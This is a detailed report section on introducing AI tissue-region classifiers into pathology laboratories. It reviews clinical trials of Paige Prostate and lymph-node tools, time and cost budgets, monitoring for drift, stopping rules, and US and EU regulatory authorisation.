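The pathologist's first diagnosis is sure to be independent of the model only if the software locks it before the model runs. Otherwise a busy pathologist can leave the field blank, look at the suggestion and then fill it in. The software should keep both the first and the final diagnosis, and prompt for a short reason when they differ. The laboratory can then separately count the errors corrected and the errors introduced after the pathologist sees the suggestion. The pathologist could also note one feature that counts against the first diagnosis, which might reduce the risk of false confirmation, but this is untested.

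The larynx results support withholding low-confidence suggestions instead of only attaching a warning to them. If the software had done this, none of the six wrong carcinoma predictions would have appeared. Little would have been lost, because low-confidence suggestions did not measurably improve agreement with the reference diagnoses (a weighted kappa of 0.53 with AI and 0.52 without). High-confidence suggestions raised it from 0.73 to 0.81. Withholding would not catch high-confidence mistakes, such as the two high-grade dysplasias that the model classified as cancer with high confidence and the pathologists had to correct themselves.

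In a seeded-error test, the laboratory attaches wrong suggestions to some archived regions with known diagnoses, mixes them with correct ones and counts how often pathologists accept the wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which experts failed to reject many false labels planted among dividing cells. The test should never use live cases, because an accepted error could affect a patient's diagnosis.

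General instruction may not be enough. The larynx readers had a video tutorial and a written guide, and some still followed low-confidence predictions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography study, efforts to shape radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference. Practice with deliberately wrong suggestions might work better, because each pathologist would see which ones they had accepted. To check this, a laboratory would have to retest them on new cases, since they might remember the answers to the old ones.

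## Running the tool in a working laboratory

A laboratory can use a region classifier only if its pathologists already read scanned slides, and many pathologists still use microscopes. The main evidence from live use comes from whole-slide tools, so a laboratory has to work out which of those tools' benefits would carry over to one that analyses only the regions a pathologist selects.

### What has to be in place first

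The laboratory has to scan slides routinely, before the pathologist reads them. If it scans only on request, the pathologist has to send the slide away and reopen the case later, and by then a stain might have come back. Someone also has to catch blurred or incomplete scans. Software can do part of this. The FDA has cleared an AI-assisted quality control program from Leica Biosystems, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026).

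The viewer has to send the selected region to the model at the correct resolution. A pathologist who pastes a screenshot into a separate program sends an image whose scale depends on the monitor and the zoom level.

The third requirement is a link to the laboratory information system, which holds the case numbers, specimen details and reports. Without it, someone has to type in the case number, and an answer can end up in the wrong patient's record. Sevim and colleagues list the main standards for these links: DICOM for images, HL7 for the accompanying data, and a profile called IHE Digital Pathology Image Acquisition. They say proprietary file formats and old computer systems still make linking difficult. *Digital Technology Is Ready. Are We?* (Allerton, 2026) reports from a European congress that connecting these systems may be harder than building the algorithms.

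The three hospitals in the study by Browning and colleagues each set up the AI differently. One launched it directly from its laboratory information system. Another exported its slides overnight, and pathologists opened the results from a separate worklist. The third used the AI company's viewer for all its prostate reporting in the study. An overnight export suits a whole-slide tool, which can finish before the pathologist starts work, but a region classifier needs a live connection because it can't start until the pathologist has drawn a box around the region.

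Referrals also need a connection to the laboratory's main systems. CAP TODAY's *What 10 large U.S. labs say about their digital pathology journeys* reports that nine of the ten laboratories handled consultations by hand or outside those systems. If such a laboratory refers a region to a subspecialist, there may be no way to match the opinion to the model's answer afterwards.

The laboratory needs a fallback for when the model is down. Browning and colleagues left out 14 of 1,660 registered cases (0.8%) because the AI platform was unavailable or the slides hadn't reached it. They didn't record technical failures systematically, so the true rate may be higher. The simplest fallback is for the pathologist to read the region unaided and order stains as before, so the laboratory has to keep enough staining capacity for a day without the model. The screen should show clearly that the model produced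 no result, because a blank field could be mistaken for a benign one.

### How many laboratories are digital

In the United States, 26% of pathology practices scan slides and only 15% use the scans for primary diagnosis, according to a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders reported in the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026). An executive at the software company Proscia gave a similar estimate of 15% to 20% in CAP TODAY's *Digital pathology leaders on momentum and AI* (2025). The change takes time even when it is funded. In the same discussion, a pathologist at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida described a two-year plan to go fully digital.

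Parts of Europe are further ahead. About half of Dutch laboratories had introduced digital pathology, according to *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024). In the UK, Allerton reports that a national network connects 18 sites and scans about 150,000 slides a month. Digital Health's *National digital pathology network expands to 15 NHS sites* (2026) gives 15, perhaps because it counts only National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. A percentage for the whole UK is harder to find, and in March 2026 the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) was still asking its members how they used digital pathology and AI.

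Pathologists in some other countries use digital slides much less. *Digital Pathology in South Africa* found that 3% of the histopathologists surveyed used them every day for routine diagnosis. *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology* found that only 10% of those surveyed in Jordan used them for routine diagnosis at all.

Adoption figures can overstate clinical use. Sevim and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 57% of 127 laboratories had digital pathology, but the survey counted research as well as clinical use. Fitt (2026), in *Digital Pathology: Who's Leading?*, warns that smaller hospitals may own scanners but scan few slides. For a region classifier, the useful figure is the share of cases that pathologists read on a screen from start to finish.

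### Articulate Pro

Browning and colleagues' Articulate Pro study is the fullest account of AI in live pathology reporting. It introduced Paige Prostate at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry, which the paper labels A, B and C in random order. The study included 1,613 prostate biopsy cases over about two years from June 2022, 1,049 of them with AI.

| Phase | What the pathologists did | Cases |
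|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Practised with the AI in a short pilot | 48 |
| 3 | Locked in a diagnosis, then saw the AI's output (second read) | 397 |
| 4 | Opened the AI's output whenever they wanted (concurrent read) | 604 |

In phase 3, the pathologist had to settle any disagreement with the tool about whether the case was benign or what its highest Grade Group was before signing the report. To do so, the pathologist could order a stain or ask a colleague. A difference between Grade Groups 4 and 5 didn't have to be settled, because it rarely affects the immediate choice of treatment.

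Site C completed only 11 cases in this phase because the detailed data entry and compulsory checks took too long. The researchers treated those cases as part of the pilot and moved on to phase 4. This suggests that a second read could add substantial work, although much of the burden came from the study's own paperwork.

At the other two sites, the protocol required an extra check in 142 of 386 cases (37%), and pathologists changed 21 reports. They raised 12 grades, lowered seven, and changed two benign diagnoses, one to cancer and one to atypical small acinar proliferation.

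Five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. One patient gained active surveillance as an option but chose more aggressive treatment, and another was no longer offered surveillance. A third became more likely to be offered treatment than watchful waiting. The fourth, the man with the newly diagnosed cancer, went onto active surveillance. The fifth continued to have blood tests for prostate-specific antigen, a protein whose level can rise with prostate cancer, but his doctors would now repeat the biopsy sooner if the level rose.

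In ten of the 19 grade changes, the final signed grade differed from the tool's suggestion. In two of these, the tool had suggested a higher grade than the pathologist, and the final grade was lower than both. The signed grade matched the second opinion in 18 of the 19. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from asking a colleague. To measure the tool's contribution, the researchers would have needed second opinions on a similar number of cases chosen without AI.

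These are the main results by site:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, phase 1 | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with immunohistochemistry, phase 4 | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted change in turnaround, in hours (95% confidence interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |
| Benign cases wrongly flagged, phase 3 | 16 of 39 | 6 of 26 | No full phase |
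| Benign cases wrongly flagged, phase 4 | 7 of 67 | 6 of 34 | 0 of 26 |
| Tool and unaided pathologist gave the same Grade Group | 117 of 183 (64%) | 50 of 98 (51%) | No full phase |

The fall in immunohistochemistry is the most convincing result. It was statistically significant at all three sites, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. The pathologists didn't seem to expect it. In a survey at the end, only one of eight agreed that AI might reduce their requests, and six were neutral.

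Turnaround, the time from a specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report, fell significantly only at Site A. Site C had a similar fall, but too few cases to rule out chance. Site B reports every case twice and times its reports for the weekly treatment meeting, so faster reading there may not lead to earlier reports.

Fewer stains can't explain most of the 30 hours saved at Site A. The share of cases with a stain request fell by about 15 percentage points, so each avoided request would have to save about 200 hours to explain the whole difference (30.1 / 0.148). Van Dooijeweert and colleagues put the usual delay for these stains at a few hours to a day. The laboratory's records show that 24.7 of the hours saved were from the time the case spent with the pathologist. More confidence or smoother software may have shortened that time, but so may lighter workloads or a change in working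 habits unrelated to AI.

The tool and the unaided pathologist agreed modestly on grade, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 at Site A and 0.38 at Site B. In a grading exercise, agreement among the study's own pathologists was 0.63, measured with a version of kappa for several readers. The tool's grade differed from the pathologist's by more than one Grade Group in 7% of cancers at Site A and 13% at Site B. Five of eight pathologists found the tool's grading output easy to interpret, and three worried that it might influence their own grades.

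The tool left 17 positive cases unflagged across phases 3 and 4. Fifteen were atypical small acinar proliferation, which the developers hadn't trained it to classify separately, and two were cancers. Pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the tool's most useful function, but in phase 3 only 43 of the 54 cases without a flag were benign.

### Weighing the design

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a tool from other changes over the same period. Browning and colleagues report no major changes in laboratory processes, and the mix of diagnoses and grades stayed similar. The staff at Sites A and B also stayed the same. At Site C, only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1, so that site's results are harder to interpret.

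Because the final reports were also the reference standard, the study gives little information about whether pathologists could safely skip the stains. If a pathologist skipped a stain on a small cancer because the tool had not flagged it, the pathologist would report the tissue as benign and the tool would count as correct.

Paige, which makes the tool, helped design the study and write the paper, and its staff are among the co-authors. It took no part in analysing the data, and the funding was public. *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022) is the study's entry in ISRCTN, a public trial register. The entry dates from August 2022, about four months after the first enrolment it lists, so readers can't use it to confirm that the researchers chose their outcomes before the study began. It also lists tumour length and the number of affected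 cores among the main outcomes, whereas the paper's main results cover diagnosis and Grade Group.

Browning and colleagues suggest that the tool might help generalists more than the specialists in their study. This is plausible, but generalists may also be more likely to accept the tool's errors.

The researchers estimate that AI could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year across the UK, but 21 changed reports at two specialist centres are weak evidence for a national figure. The observed rate of changes that might affect treatment was 1.3%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

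### The CONFIDENT trials in Utrecht

In two Dutch trials, pathologists at University Medical Center Utrecht alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without it. This design protects against slow changes over time better than a before-and-after comparison does. In the AI arm, the laboratory also stained everything that looked free of cancer, to find cancers that both the pathologist and the tool had missed.

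CONFIDENT-B tested a tool that looks for breast cancer in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to receive fluid draining from the tumour. CONFIDENT-P tested Paige Prostate's detection module (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*).

| | Articulate Pro | CONFIDENT-B | CONFIDENT-P |
|---|---|---|---|
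| Size | 1,613 cases | 190 specimens | 82 patients |
| Comparison | Before and after | Alternating two-week periods | Alternating two-week periods |
| Extra check on benign results | Only where the tool disagreed, in phase 3 | Stains on all of them | Stains on all of them |
| Effect on stains | Fewer at all three sites | Fewer per metastasis found, after adjustment | Fewer per cancer found |
| Effect on reading time | Not the main measure | 3 min 41 s with AI, 6 min 4 s without | 139 s per slide with AI, 112 s without (not significant) |

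The main result of CONFIDENT-B depends on a statistical adjustment. Pathologists needed stains to find the cancer in 10 of 25 positive specimens with AI and 15 of 34 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (relative risk 0.91). The AI arm happened to have more of the tiniest clusters of tumour cells, which are hard to see without a stain. After adjusting for the size of the metastases, van Dooijeweert and colleagues obtained a relative risk of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable, but with so few metastases, the adjusted result is less reassuring than a clear difference in the raw figures would be.

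The faster reading is also uncertain, because the trial had only 27 timings and 23 were of the same pathologist.

The stains on negative specimens revealed two micrometastases, deposits of less than 2 mm, that pathologists had missed while using the AI. In one, heat damage from surgery hid the tumour cells on the standard stain. In the other, the tool had outlined tumour cells, but only in the colours for low and medium suspicion, and the pathologist overlooked them. The tool marked about ten areas per slide, or roughly 95 per specimen, so a pathologist might understandably skip the less suspicious ones.

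Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI saved about €3,000, at €25 per stain. They suggest that the savings would easily outweigh a price of €1 to €3 per image. But the laboratory would pay for every slide and save money on only some. The 100 specimens read with AI averaged 9.5 slides each, so the software would cost about €9 to €28 per specimen. The estimated savings come to about €32 per specimen, which would leave a margin of €4 to €23 before the costs of computers and support.

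In CONFIDENT-P, the relative risk of using immunohistochemistry per patient with detected cancer was 0.55 with AI (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72). However, control pathologists read the standard slides with immunohistochemistry, while those with AI requested it as needed and for slides that looked benign. Some of the reduction may therefore come from ordering stains later, which a laboratory could do without AI. ASCO's *The CONFIDENT-P trial* lists research funding from Paige to the lead author's institution.

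The Utrecht group explains in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* that stains provide a reference standard for finding tumours, but that grading has none. Staining every negative case in Articulate Pro would have shown whether pathologists missed cancers, but not whether the 19 grade changes were right.

### What carries over to a region classifier

All three studies tested tools that find the suspicious regions themselves, so they give no direct evidence about a region classifier in live use. The PathChat+ and DALPHIN tests used regions selected by pathologists, but the tissue was archived and the results did not affect any patient's report.

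The reduction in stains is the benefit most likely to carry over. Browning and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic uncertainty accounted for 59% of immunohistochemistry requests for prostate biopsies. In these cases the pathologist has already found the tissue and wants help interpreting it, which is what a region classifier offers.

The better detection of small metastases in Utrecht is less likely to carry over to a region classifier, which would help only with deposits that the pathologist had noticed. In Utrecht, unaided pathologists found 7 of 14 micrometastases on the standard stain, compared with 8 of 10 with AI.

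The laboratories were also unusual, because all three studies took place in academic centres that were already digital. Few reports come from ordinary laboratories. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* describes one such laboratory, and its authors knew of no earlier report on how pathologists use AI in their everyday work.

### A time budget for a region tool

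A region classifier adds work to every case where the pathologist uses it but saves work in only some of them. The following budget shows how the added and saved work might balance. The times are assumptions unless a source is named, and a laboratory should replace them with its own measurements.

| Step | Time per region |
|---|---|
| Draw the box and record a first diagnosis | 20 seconds |
| Wait for the answer | 10 seconds |
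| Read the answer and compare it with the tissue | 15 seconds |

With two regions per case, the pathologist spends 90 seconds, while an avoided stain saves perhaps five minutes. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that reading the stained slides from a lymph node specimen takes about one minute. The other four minutes are an allowance for ordering the stain, reopening the case and remembering the question.

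The tool therefore saves the pathologist time only if it avoids a stain in at least 30% of the cases where it is used (1.5 / 5). This makes the choice of cases very important. Suppose that a laboratory has Site A's figures, with stain requests in 39 of 100 cases before AI and 24 afterwards:

| | Used on all 100 cases | Used only on the 39 that would have had a stain |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the tool | 150 minutes | 59 minutes |
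| Time saved by avoiding 15 requests | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Net result | 75 minutes lost | 16 minutes gained |

The 15 avoided requests come from a whole-slide tool, so a region classifier may avoid more or fewer. Delays also affect the result. If each answer took 60 seconds instead of 10, the tool would have to avoid a stain in 63% of cases to break even, unless the pathologist could do something useful while waiting.

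Avoiding a referral is worth more. If a second opinion takes two pathologists a total of 15 minutes, the tool saves as much time as it uses when it avoids a referral in one of every ten cases. Patients whose cases are not referred may also get their reports days earlier.

A laboratory with 1,000 cases a year would save less than three hours of pathologists' time by using the tool on the 390 uncertain ones. It would also avoid 150 stain requests, saving €7,500 if each is for one stain at the €50 price that Flach and colleagues give. If the pathologist wrongly trusted a benign result from the model in one of every 50 avoided requests, the laboratory would miss three cancers, a harm that those savings wouldn't justify.

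A safer way to start is to let pathologists add a stain because of the model's answer, but not cancel one. The laboratory would save nothing at first, but it would learn how often a "benign" answer was wrong on the tissue that worries its pathologists. Once stains had shown no cancer in about 300 regions the model had called benign, enough to rule out an error rate of 1%, the laboratory could let pathologists skip the stain in the kinds of case it had tested.

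### Monitoring after launch

A tool that works well in its first month can get worse without anyone noticing. *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes* (2025) requires English screening services to keep monitoring digital reporting after they introduce it. The Royal College of Pathologists wants national reference datasets and shared monitoring tools for AI, according to Pathology in Practice's *RCPath calls for improved regulation of AI in pathology*. Until these are available, each laboratory needs its own monitoring system.

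The laboratory should start with the log of selected regions and model outputs, and link each entry to the signed diagnosis and to any later stain or second opinion. These often provide the best evidence of whether the model or the pathologist was right. Recording the scanner and stain batch also lets staff trace a sudden change in the model's outputs to its cause.

**Discordance review.** Someone should regularly review cases in which the model and the signed report disagree. The selection rule has to be narrow enough to keep the workload practical. In Articulate Pro, the protocol required an extra check in 37% of cases, which would mean 370 checks in a laboratory with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year. The laboratory could limit the review to disagreements that would change treatment, and should add a random sample of cases in which the model and pathologist agreed.

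**Audit of unselected tissue.** To find cancers outside the logged boxes, a second pathologist should read all the slides from a random sample of benign cases, without seeing which regions the first pathologist chose. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 1% of benign cases contained a missed cancer, an audit of 100 cases would have only a 63% chance of finding at least one. A laboratory that has a whole-slide tool could also run it on the benign cases and give the flagged ones to the second pathologist. This would find more missed cancers for the same amount of reading, but it can't replace the random sample, because the tool will miss some cancers too.

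**Drift.** To check whether the model's accuracy has changed, the laboratory should keep about 100 regions with known diagnoses, along with their slides, tissue blocks and exact coordinates, and use them whenever it changes something:

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| New or repaired scanner | Rescan the slides and run the model on the same tissue |
| New stain supplier or staining machine | Cut and stain fresh sections from the stored blocks, then compare the answers with the old ones |
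| New viewer or network software | Send the stored image regions again and look for any change in the answers |
| New model version | Repeat the local validation |

Using the same coordinates removes differences in how pathologists choose regions. In the software check, a model that always gives the same output for the same input should return identical answers. Chat models can vary from run to run, so the laboratory should send each region several times before and after the change. A new model version may also need new regulatory authorisation.

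Slow changes are harder to detect. Suppose a laboratory submits 100 regions a week and the model normally agrees with the pathologist's first diagnosis on 90% of them. Random variation alone could lower a week's figure to about 81%, three standard errors below the average. If the true rate fell to 85%, the weekly figure would have only about a 10% chance of dropping below that limit. Over four weeks, the limit would be 85.5%, and the chance of detecting the same fall would be more than half. The laboratory should plot both the weekly figure, which shows sudden failures sooner, and the four-week figure, which is better for detecting gradual ones.

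A change in the model, a change among the pathologists (such as new staff) or a harder mix of cases could each lower agreement. Running the stored regions through the model again will help to tell these causes apart, because their tissue and diagnoses stay the same.

### When to switch it off

The laboratory should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. It should suspend the tool immediately if an answer is attached to the wrong patient, if the software changes without notice, or if an update that should have had no effect changes the answers on the stored regions.

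Other rules depend on the number of misses. If validation suggested that the model misses 1% of the cancers it receives, the laboratory should expect about three misses in 300 cancers. If the miss rate hadn't changed, the chance of eight or more would be only about 1%, so eight is a sensible limit for suspending the tool. A single serious miss should lead to a review of the case, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

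One named pathologist should have the authority to switch the tool off without waiting for a committee or the supplier. The laboratory also needs a plan for patients whose reports have already gone out. If a scanner fault began on 1 March and staff found it on 20 March, the log should let them list every case in which the model gave an answer on a slide scanned by that machine between those dates. A pathologist can then reread the cases in which the answer might have affected the report, starting with those where someone saw the answer "benign" and didn't order a stain.

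## What regulators authorise a tissue classifier to do

Regulators authorise a particular version of a diagnostic model for a stated purpose, called the intended use. A laboratory that uses the model in another way can't rely on the authorisation. In the United States, the FDA publishes many of the reviews behind its decisions, so anyone can compare a tool's authorised uses with the evidence for them.

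### Reading an intended-use statement

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021. Its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, answers the questions a laboratory should ask about any such tool:

| Question | Paige Prostate in the United States |
|---|---|
| Which tissue? | Prostate needle biopsies with the standard stain |
| Which equipment? | The Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and Paige's own viewer, FullFocus |
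| Who uses it? | Pathologists |
| What goes in? | A whole-slide image |
| What comes out? | "Suspicious" or "not suspicious" and, on a suspicious slide, the one point most likely to be cancer |
| When does the pathologist see the output? | After reviewing the whole slide and deciding on a diagnosis |
| What must the pathologist still do? | The complete usual evaluation, with extra stains or second opinions where needed |

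The intended use in the US is as a second read, so a pathologist there who opens the output while still examining the slide is outside that use. In the last phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists at the English hospitals could open the output while they were still examining the slide.

The US version also gives no help with grading or measuring cancer. Most of the reports that changed in Articulate Pro had a change of grade, and the US authorisation excludes grading. According to Sectra's *Paige Prostate Detect*, the European version of the detection tool adds a heat map to the single point. The product's name isn't enough to establish what the tool may do, so a buyer should ask for the statement that applies to its own country and software version.

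### The evidence behind the authorisation

The FDA reviewed tests of Paige Prostate alone and a study of pathologists using it. In the main test of the software alone, it had a sensitivity of 94.5% on 311 cancer slides and a specificity of 94.0% on 417 benign ones. About half of the cancers measured 0.5 mm or less. A cancer slide counted as detected only if the software also marked a point on or near the cancer. It missed nine cancer slides and flagged another eight in the wrong place. Without the location requirement, its sensitivity would have been 97.1%.

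In a smaller test of consistency, operators scanned 36 benign slides on each of three scanners. The software gave the correct answer on all three scans for only 30 of the slides. It gave seven wrong answers across the other six, with at least one on each, so its answer for each of those six slides depended on the scan.

In the reader study, 16 pathologists, two of them specialists in urological pathology, read 171 cancer slides and 356 benign ones. They read each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's output. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which meant that they wanted a stain, a deeper cut or a colleague's opinion. These are the average results on the cancer slides:

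| Pathologist's answer | Unaided | With Paige Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Defer | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer | 18.0 | 5.4 |

The FDA counted "defer" as a positive answer, so pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8% with the software, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity barely changed. In about four in five of the corrected misses, pathologists changed their answer from "no cancer" to "defer", so the software mostly prompted them to investigate further.

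Two generalists gained 24 and 19 points, and without them the average gain would be 5.3. The two specialists gained an average of 2.9. No group read the slides twice without the software, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the slides a second time.

The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". Pathologists would order stains in practice but couldn't during the study. Many patients also have cancer in several cores, so missing it in one may not change the diagnosis.

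Paige Prostate had no close predecessor, so it went through the FDA's De Novo route, which creates a category for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. A later product can enter that category through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets requirements for the category, called special controls. The label must cover most of the questions in the first table and describe situations in which the software may fail. The manufacturer must test the software's consistency across scanners, operators and sites, and compare intended users' performance with and without it. In an equivalent comparison for a region classifier, those users should choose the regions.

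### What the FDA has authorised since

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counted only seven authorised AI tools for whole-slide images by April 2026, four of them stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The table adds a tool for Pap tests and two later clearances:

| Tool | Authorised | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | Finds possible prostate cancer |
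| Hologic Genius Cervical AI | January 2024 | Finds cells for a person to examine in Pap tests |
| Ibex Galen Second Read | January 2025 | Finds possible prostate cancer on slides a pathologist has called benign |
| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Predicts the risk that prostate cancer will spread or cause death |
| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | Predicts the risk that breast cancer will spread |
| Leica's quality control program | 2026 | Flags faulty scans |

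None of these tools has US authorisation to grade cancer.

The FDA cleared Galen Second Read under the regulation created for Paige Prostate. It must be the product Ibex sells as Ibex Prostate Detect, since 510k Database's *K241232 Galen™ Second Read™* lists only one submission from the company. According to Innolitics, pathologists' sensitivity rose by 3.5 percentage points in the product's reader study, and their specificity fell by 3.2 points. If one slide in five contained cancer, pathologists would detect seven more cancer slides per 1,000 slides and raise about 26 more false alarms.

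ArteraAI Prostate is used after a pathologist has diagnosed cancer. In the workflow described by the FDA, the pathologist picks the slide or slides with the highest Gleason score, and the software returns the patient's ten-year risks. In the main clinical study, the cancer spread within ten years in an estimated 28.1% of high-risk patients and 3.3% of low-risk ones. The pathologist therefore selects part of the input, but selects whole slides instead of regions within them, and the software doesn't make a diagnosis.

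The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on 4 May (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The tool combines slides with the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) stresses that it is prognostic, not predictive. It estimates how the disease will develop but doesn't identify which patients will benefit from a particular treatment.

Secondary descriptions can obscure this distinction. The FDA's summary of ArteraAI Prostate covers only risk estimates, and any clinical data the laboratory enters appear in the report without affecting the result. Innolitics, however, describes the tool as predicting the benefit of hormone therapy from a slide and clinical data. A laboratory should read the regulator's own document before buying a tool.

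### Regions chosen by the user

Software that analyses regions chosen by a pathologist has been on the US market for about 20 years. With Aperio's system, the pathologist outlines areas of tumour and the software scores the HER2 stain from 0 to 3+, according to Innolitics' *SCANSCOPE XT SYSTEM*. For a Ventana system that scores hormone receptors, the FDA made choosing the tumour areas "the sole responsibility of the Pathologist". Users of a third system must check every automated score against the glass slide under a microscope, according to Innolitics' *GENASIS HIPATH IHC FAMILY*.

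These tools measure a stain in tissue that a pathologist has already identified as tumour. None of the tools in these records is authorised to name a diagnosis for a region the user selects. Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* lists only Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read in the category for finding cancer, and the category's definition refers to whole-slide images. A company with a region classifier might persuade the FDA that its product belongs in this category, but a new De Novo request seems more likely because the input and output both differ.

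A diagnostic model inside a cleared slide viewer needs its own authorisation, because the FDA excludes AI image analysis from its product code for slide viewers. The FDA's *Product Classification* for quality control software, which detects faults in scans, rules out using the software's output for diagnosis.

### Why PathChat DX's designation isn't an authorisation

In January 2025, Modella AI announced that PathChat DX, its commercial extension of PathChat, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation gives a developer earlier and more frequent contact with FDA reviewers and priority when it applies for authorisation. It is for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious disease, and the FDA can grant it before the developer has shown that the device is safe and effective. It does not authorise US laboratories to use the product for patients.

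Authorisation can come years after a breakthrough designation. *Paige.AI Nabs FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for First AI-driven Cancer Diagnosis* (Mulero, 2019) reported the company's designation in March 2019, two and a half years before Paige Prostate was authorised. Artera said only that its own designation "may expedite" the process. PathAI (2026) announced a designation in March for a tool that analyses skin slides. A supplier that advertises a designation should be able to say whether its device also has a De Novo or 510(k) number, which a laboratory can look up.

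### Changes that take a tool outside its authorisation

The version of Paige Prostate that the FDA reviewed was locked, so it can't keep learning from the slides it analyses. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to change an authorised tool significantly. Alternatively, it can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA in advance. The plan covers each planned change, how the manufacturer will test it and what could go wrong. If the test results meet the agreed limits, the manufacturer can make the change without another submission.

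ArteraAI Prostate has such a plan for adding scanners, while the 510k Database lists none for Galen Second Read. In August 2026, Proscia received a plan for its slide viewer that covers additional scanners, image formats and displays, according to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026). The plan covers the manufacturer's changes and does not let the laboratory make its own. Before switching scanners, a laboratory should ask for written confirmation that the manufacturer has qualified the new model.

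For a region classifier, the selection protocol would matter as much as the scanner. Suppose that the FDA had authorised one for 2 mm regions of prostate biopsy, chosen by a pathologist on a named scanner, with the answer shown only after the pathologist records a diagnosis:

| Change in the laboratory | Still within the authorisation? |
|---|---|
| Using the tool only when the pathologist is unsure | Yes, because this narrows the use |
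| Drawing 0.5 mm regions | No |
| Letting software choose the regions | No |
| Pasting in screenshots | No, because the scale and image format may differ |
| Showing the answer before the first diagnosis | No |
| Submitting tissue from a removed prostate | No |
| Skipping a stain because the model answered "benign" | Doubtful, if the label requires the complete usual evaluation |

A laboratory could make several of these changes in a viewer's settings without changing the model, so someone should check every change to the protocol against the label. US doctors may use an authorised device outside its label, but the laboratory itself must then show that the altered test works.

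### Building or adapting a model in the United States

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses itself. In 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have gradually applied its device requirements to these tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that the tests are professional services and not devices. The FDA restored its earlier regulation that September.

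These laboratories still have to follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules on laboratory quality. If a laboratory has built a test or modified an authorised one, it must establish the test's accuracy, precision and other performance characteristics before reporting patients' results. For a region classifier, this means validating it locally. CLIA doesn't require proof that a test leads to better treatment. New York State has its own review for many tests that lack FDA authorisation.

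The ruling was about laboratory tests in general, and it is less clear how far it protects image analysis software. A hospital that trains a model and uses it only within its own testing service has the strongest claim to that protection. A company that sells the same model to laboratories is distributing a device and can't avoid FDA review by calling it a laboratory-developed test. A hospital that gives its model to other hospitals may be in a similar position, so it should get legal advice before sharing it.

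### The European Union

Under the EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, software intended to diagnose cancer normally falls into class C, the second-highest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before the manufacturer can apply a CE mark. Some older products are still on sale under transitional rules, and their manufacturers were allowed to certify them without this assessment. Buyers can check for this by asking which law the CE mark is based on.

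Article 5(5) of the regulation lets a hospital or other health institution make and use its own diagnostic devices without a CE mark. The device must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must:

- keep the device within the same legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale
- work under a quality management system, in a laboratory that meets the ISO 15189 standard or equivalent national rules
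- publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from its clinical use
- from 31 December 2030, justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs

A hospital that retrains a commercial model or uses it on a new kind of tissue may become the maker of an in-house device and would then have to meet these conditions.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI diagnostics that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Users must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training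 and authority.

A pathologist's signature wouldn't satisfy these duties if the pathologist had no training in the tool's weaknesses or no time to question its answer. Recording the pathologist's first diagnosis and logging overrides would help to show that the oversight was real.

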